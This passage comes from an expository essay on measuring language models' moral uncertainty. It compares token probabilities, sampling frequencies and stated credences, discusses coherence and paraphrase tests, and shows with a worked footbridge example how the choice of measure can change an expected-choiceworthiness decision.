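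Variation between runs doesn't prove moral doubt either. Sauter and Schirmer found that some small, older models were split about as often as people were, but not on the same scenarios. They attribute this to noise. Variation also depends on sampling settings. Keeling and Street point out that some methods keep only the most likely tokens. If a model gives one single-token verdict a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, a method that keeps the smallest set of tokens covering half the probability will always produce the first. They suggest a temperature of 1 with no tokens cut off, but say that researchers still need a reason to think the resulting frequencies would reflect credences.

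### Stated confidence

By stating a probability, a model can at least separate its degree of belief from its choice. It can say that pushing is 70% likely to be right and still refuse to push. Keeling and Street object that software samples this figure at random like any other text, so a single report is unreliable. Many reports within a narrow range, such as 93% to 97%, would be better evidence. But similar reports can also come from a trained habit, as with models that report 90% confidence on nearly everything.

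Smolin and Wilder's results are the best evidence in favour of stated probabilities. For the most capable models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other available answers combined. For weak models, it was much less informative.

The researchers used the stated probabilities to set the scale of z, so this comparison tests whether those probabilities put cases in the right order, not whether a stated 0.7 is a belief of 0.7. To test the scale separately, they told models to act above a given probability, or gave them costs or bets that implied the same threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models shown, switched close to the threshold in all three versions, whereas weaker models switched at different points depending on how the choice was framed.

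A capable model's stated probability is therefore the most promising of the three measures. It could still be worse on moral questions than on factual ones, since developers often train models to sound balanced about controversial subjects. A stated 50% might reflect that training rather than the model's credence.

### Before reasoning, after it, or averaged over traces?

A model's stated probabilities can depend on the reasoning it writes first. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each area, then sampled five stated probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation within a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. They therefore distinguish the model, meaning its weights, from an instance, meaning the model together with the text in its context, because two instances of one model can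 have different beliefs.

The case for measuring direct answers is that no single argument has shaped them. If a model happens to begin a trace with the rights of the person on the footbridge, its later confidence partly depends on where it started. But a direct answer may reflect only superficial features of the question, and a model that hasn't worked out who would be harmed has no considered view to measure. Quick moral reactions could still be evidence, and direct answers could be a useful baseline even if reasoning should sometimes override them. This defense is weaker for complicated dilemmas, where the model may need several steps just to understand the facts.

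Measuring probabilities after reasoning gives the model a chance to notice relevant facts and weigh objections, which people usually want from a moral judgment. But another reasoning trace might have led to the opposite judgment with equal confidence. People's considered views also depend on which arguments they happened to meet, and we still say they hold those views. This comparison supports attributing a belief to one instance of the model, but it doesn't justify attributing the same belief to the model as a whole. The instance's belief is the relevant one for predicting the rest of its conversation.

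Averaging over traces describes the model better than a single trace does, because it includes arguments the model could have written but didn't. However, the average weights arguments by how often the model writes them, and a common argument can be a bad one. If nine traces repeat a cliché and one contains a decisive objection, the objection barely changes the average. Researchers could give better arguments more weight, but the result would then depend partly on the moral views of whoever judged the arguments, whereas it is clear what an unweighted average measures.

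An average can also hide disagreement between instances that are nearly certain of opposite verdicts. Averaging answer-token probabilities after reasoning adds little to counting verdicts, since each probability is usually close to 0 or 1. It is better to average the credences stated after each trace, over several wordings of the question, and to report their spread. Averaging still does not remove the model's tendency to output particular figures.

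### Would narrowing be a fault?

On factual questions, accuracy can show whether a narrower answer distribution is justified. Suppose reasoning raises the share of runs in which a model gives its top answer from 60% to 93%. If answers given that consistently are right about 93% of the time, the increase was justified. Nobody can make this comparison for a moral question that has no agreed answer.

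Sauter and Schirmer compared models with human opinion by surveying 132 people about 20 of their scenarios. On 12 of the 20, between 30% and 70% of people chose the action that broke the rule. GPT models and the Claude 4.5 models were that evenly split on at most four. Sauter and Schirmer call these models overconfident but warn that human judgment isn't an ideal target, partly because people favour those close to them.

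The 30–70% range measures disagreement between people, which is different from doubt. If 60% of people are certain that an action is wrong and 40% are certain that it isn't, nobody is in doubt. In a society where almost everyone accepted slavery, a model that matched public opinion would have been nearly certain that slavery was permissible. Disagreement may be a reason for doubt, especially when the people who disagree are well informed and have thought carefully, but the size of the split doesn't show how much doubt is justified.

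Dickerson and colleagues look at hesitation within a person, which is closer to the right comparison. They argue that being unable to choose between two patients can be a sign of unresolved moral conflict, and that a model that never hesitates may hide uncertainty that matters. But people may hesitate because a choice is painful, even when they are sure which option is right.

Whether narrowing is a fault also depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On that view, narrowing is an improvement or an error depending on whether the answer it favors is true, even if no one can tell. A realist can treat moral credence like any other credence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) models confidence as a probability over possible states of the world, with one correct answer in each, and a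 realist could apply this model to moral questions.

Anti-realists deny that such independent truths exist, and many would reject this picture. If moral claims express attitudes, disagreement between runs might reflect mixed attitudes rather than uncertainty about a moral fact. A narrower spread of answers could then be a fault if the model's verdicts stopped reflecting some of the values it was meant to weigh. If moral claims are true only relative to a set of values, a model could be right to give one firm verdict for each set but wrong to present any of those verdicts as the only answer.

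Narrowing is not a fault in itself on either view. A model has a reason to become more certain if it notices that everyone affected has consented, but not if it always opens with the same argument or has learned from mathematics to commit to an answer early. The answer distribution would look the same in both cases, so judging whether the narrowing is justified requires other tests.

### Tests that need no answer key

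Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating something inside a model as a belief. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. They point out that researchers can't test accuracy on contested questions, such as whether humans have free will. Most of the moral questions at issue here are also contested.

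We can test whether credences are coherent, meaning that they follow the laws of probability, without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a person's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Likewise, a model's credences are incoherent if it gives 0.9 to "this lie is wrong" and 0.6 to "this lie is not wrong". This test is hard to pass in practice. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that the accuracy of one method for reading truth from a model's activations fell from over 80% on common facts to between 40% and 60% when the sentences included negations.

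Passing a coherence test is less conclusive than failing one. Herrmann and Levinstein note that tracking "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as tracking "this is true". A model might therefore have coherent probabilities about what people consider wrong but no separate view about what is wrong. A fanatic who gives every moral claim a credence of 0 or 1 can also be perfectly coherent.

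Stability under paraphrase is another test, since a credence in a proposition shouldn't depend on how it's worded. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that surface edits had little effect on moral verdicts. Changing the point of view, or asking for the verdict before the explanation, shifted blame systematically even though the moral facts stayed the same. If a model is nearly certain under each format but reaches different verdicts, its certainty in each verdict depends partly on the format. However, a model should change its verdict when a new detail matters morally, and people disagree about which details do.

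Researchers can also test whether a model's credences move in the right direction after it receives new evidence, as *BASIL* does. In one example, a boy asks to borrow a friend's computer game, and the researchers ask for a new fact that should make his action more likely to be moral. If a model became less sure that he had acted morally after seeing that fact, it would be updating in the wrong direction.

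The Martingale Score from He and colleagues tests whether the changes are predictable in advance, but it relies on a judge's reading of the text. Asking the model for its credence at each stage would test this more directly. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time, and note that philosophers agree less about such requirements than about coherence at a single moment.

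These tests can show that narrowing was unjustified, for example if reasoning makes a model certain of incompatible claims. But passing them doesn't show that the narrowing was justified, because a model with terrible moral views could pass them all.

### How the measure can change a decision

The choice of measure can affect what a model does if developers use its credences to guide decisions. One approach to moral uncertainty gives each moral theory a weight equal to one's credence in it. *Accounting for Context* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems, using credences over ethical theories to rank actions. A common rule is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

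$$EC(a)=\sum_t c(t)\,V_t(a),$$

where c(t) is the credence in theory t and V_t(a) is how good or bad that theory considers action a.

The footbridge dilemma can illustrate this with two theories and invented values. Pushing has a value of +4 under an outcome-based theory, for a net saving of four lives, and −10 under a duty-based theory. Not pushing has a value of 0 under both. If c is the credence in the outcome-based theory, the expected choiceworthiness of pushing is 4c − 10(1 − c), so the rule recommends pushing only if c is above about 0.71.

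Suppose developers ask a model which theory is right, and 60% of its traces favour outcomes. They could get all of these results from the same model:

| How they measure credence | Credence in the outcome theory | Value of pushing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability, direct answer | 0.80 | +1.2 | Push |
| Answer-token probability, after a trace favouring outcomes | 0.98 | +3.7 | Push |
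| Answer-token probability, after a trace favouring duties | 0.02 | −9.7 | Don't push |
| Sampling frequency after reasoning | 0.60 | −1.6 | Don't push |
| Stated credence, after a trace favouring outcomes | 0.75 | +0.5 | Push |
| Stated credence, averaged over traces | 0.63 | −1.2 | Don't push |

A system that ran the model once and used the answer-token probability would push in 60% of cases, while one that averaged over many runs would never push. The choice of measure matters less when the theories' values are less closely balanced. If pushing had a value of −3 under the duty-based theory, every measure in the table would lead to pushing except the token probability after a trace favouring duties.

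Narrowing could also reverse the decision. If training or longer reasoning raised the outcome theory's sampling frequency from 0.60 to 0.93, the value of pushing would rise from −1.6 to +3.0. The increase would be a good reason to push if the model had found a better argument for that theory. But the same increase would occur if its credence had stayed at 0.60 and it had only begun to name the slightly likelier theory more consistently.
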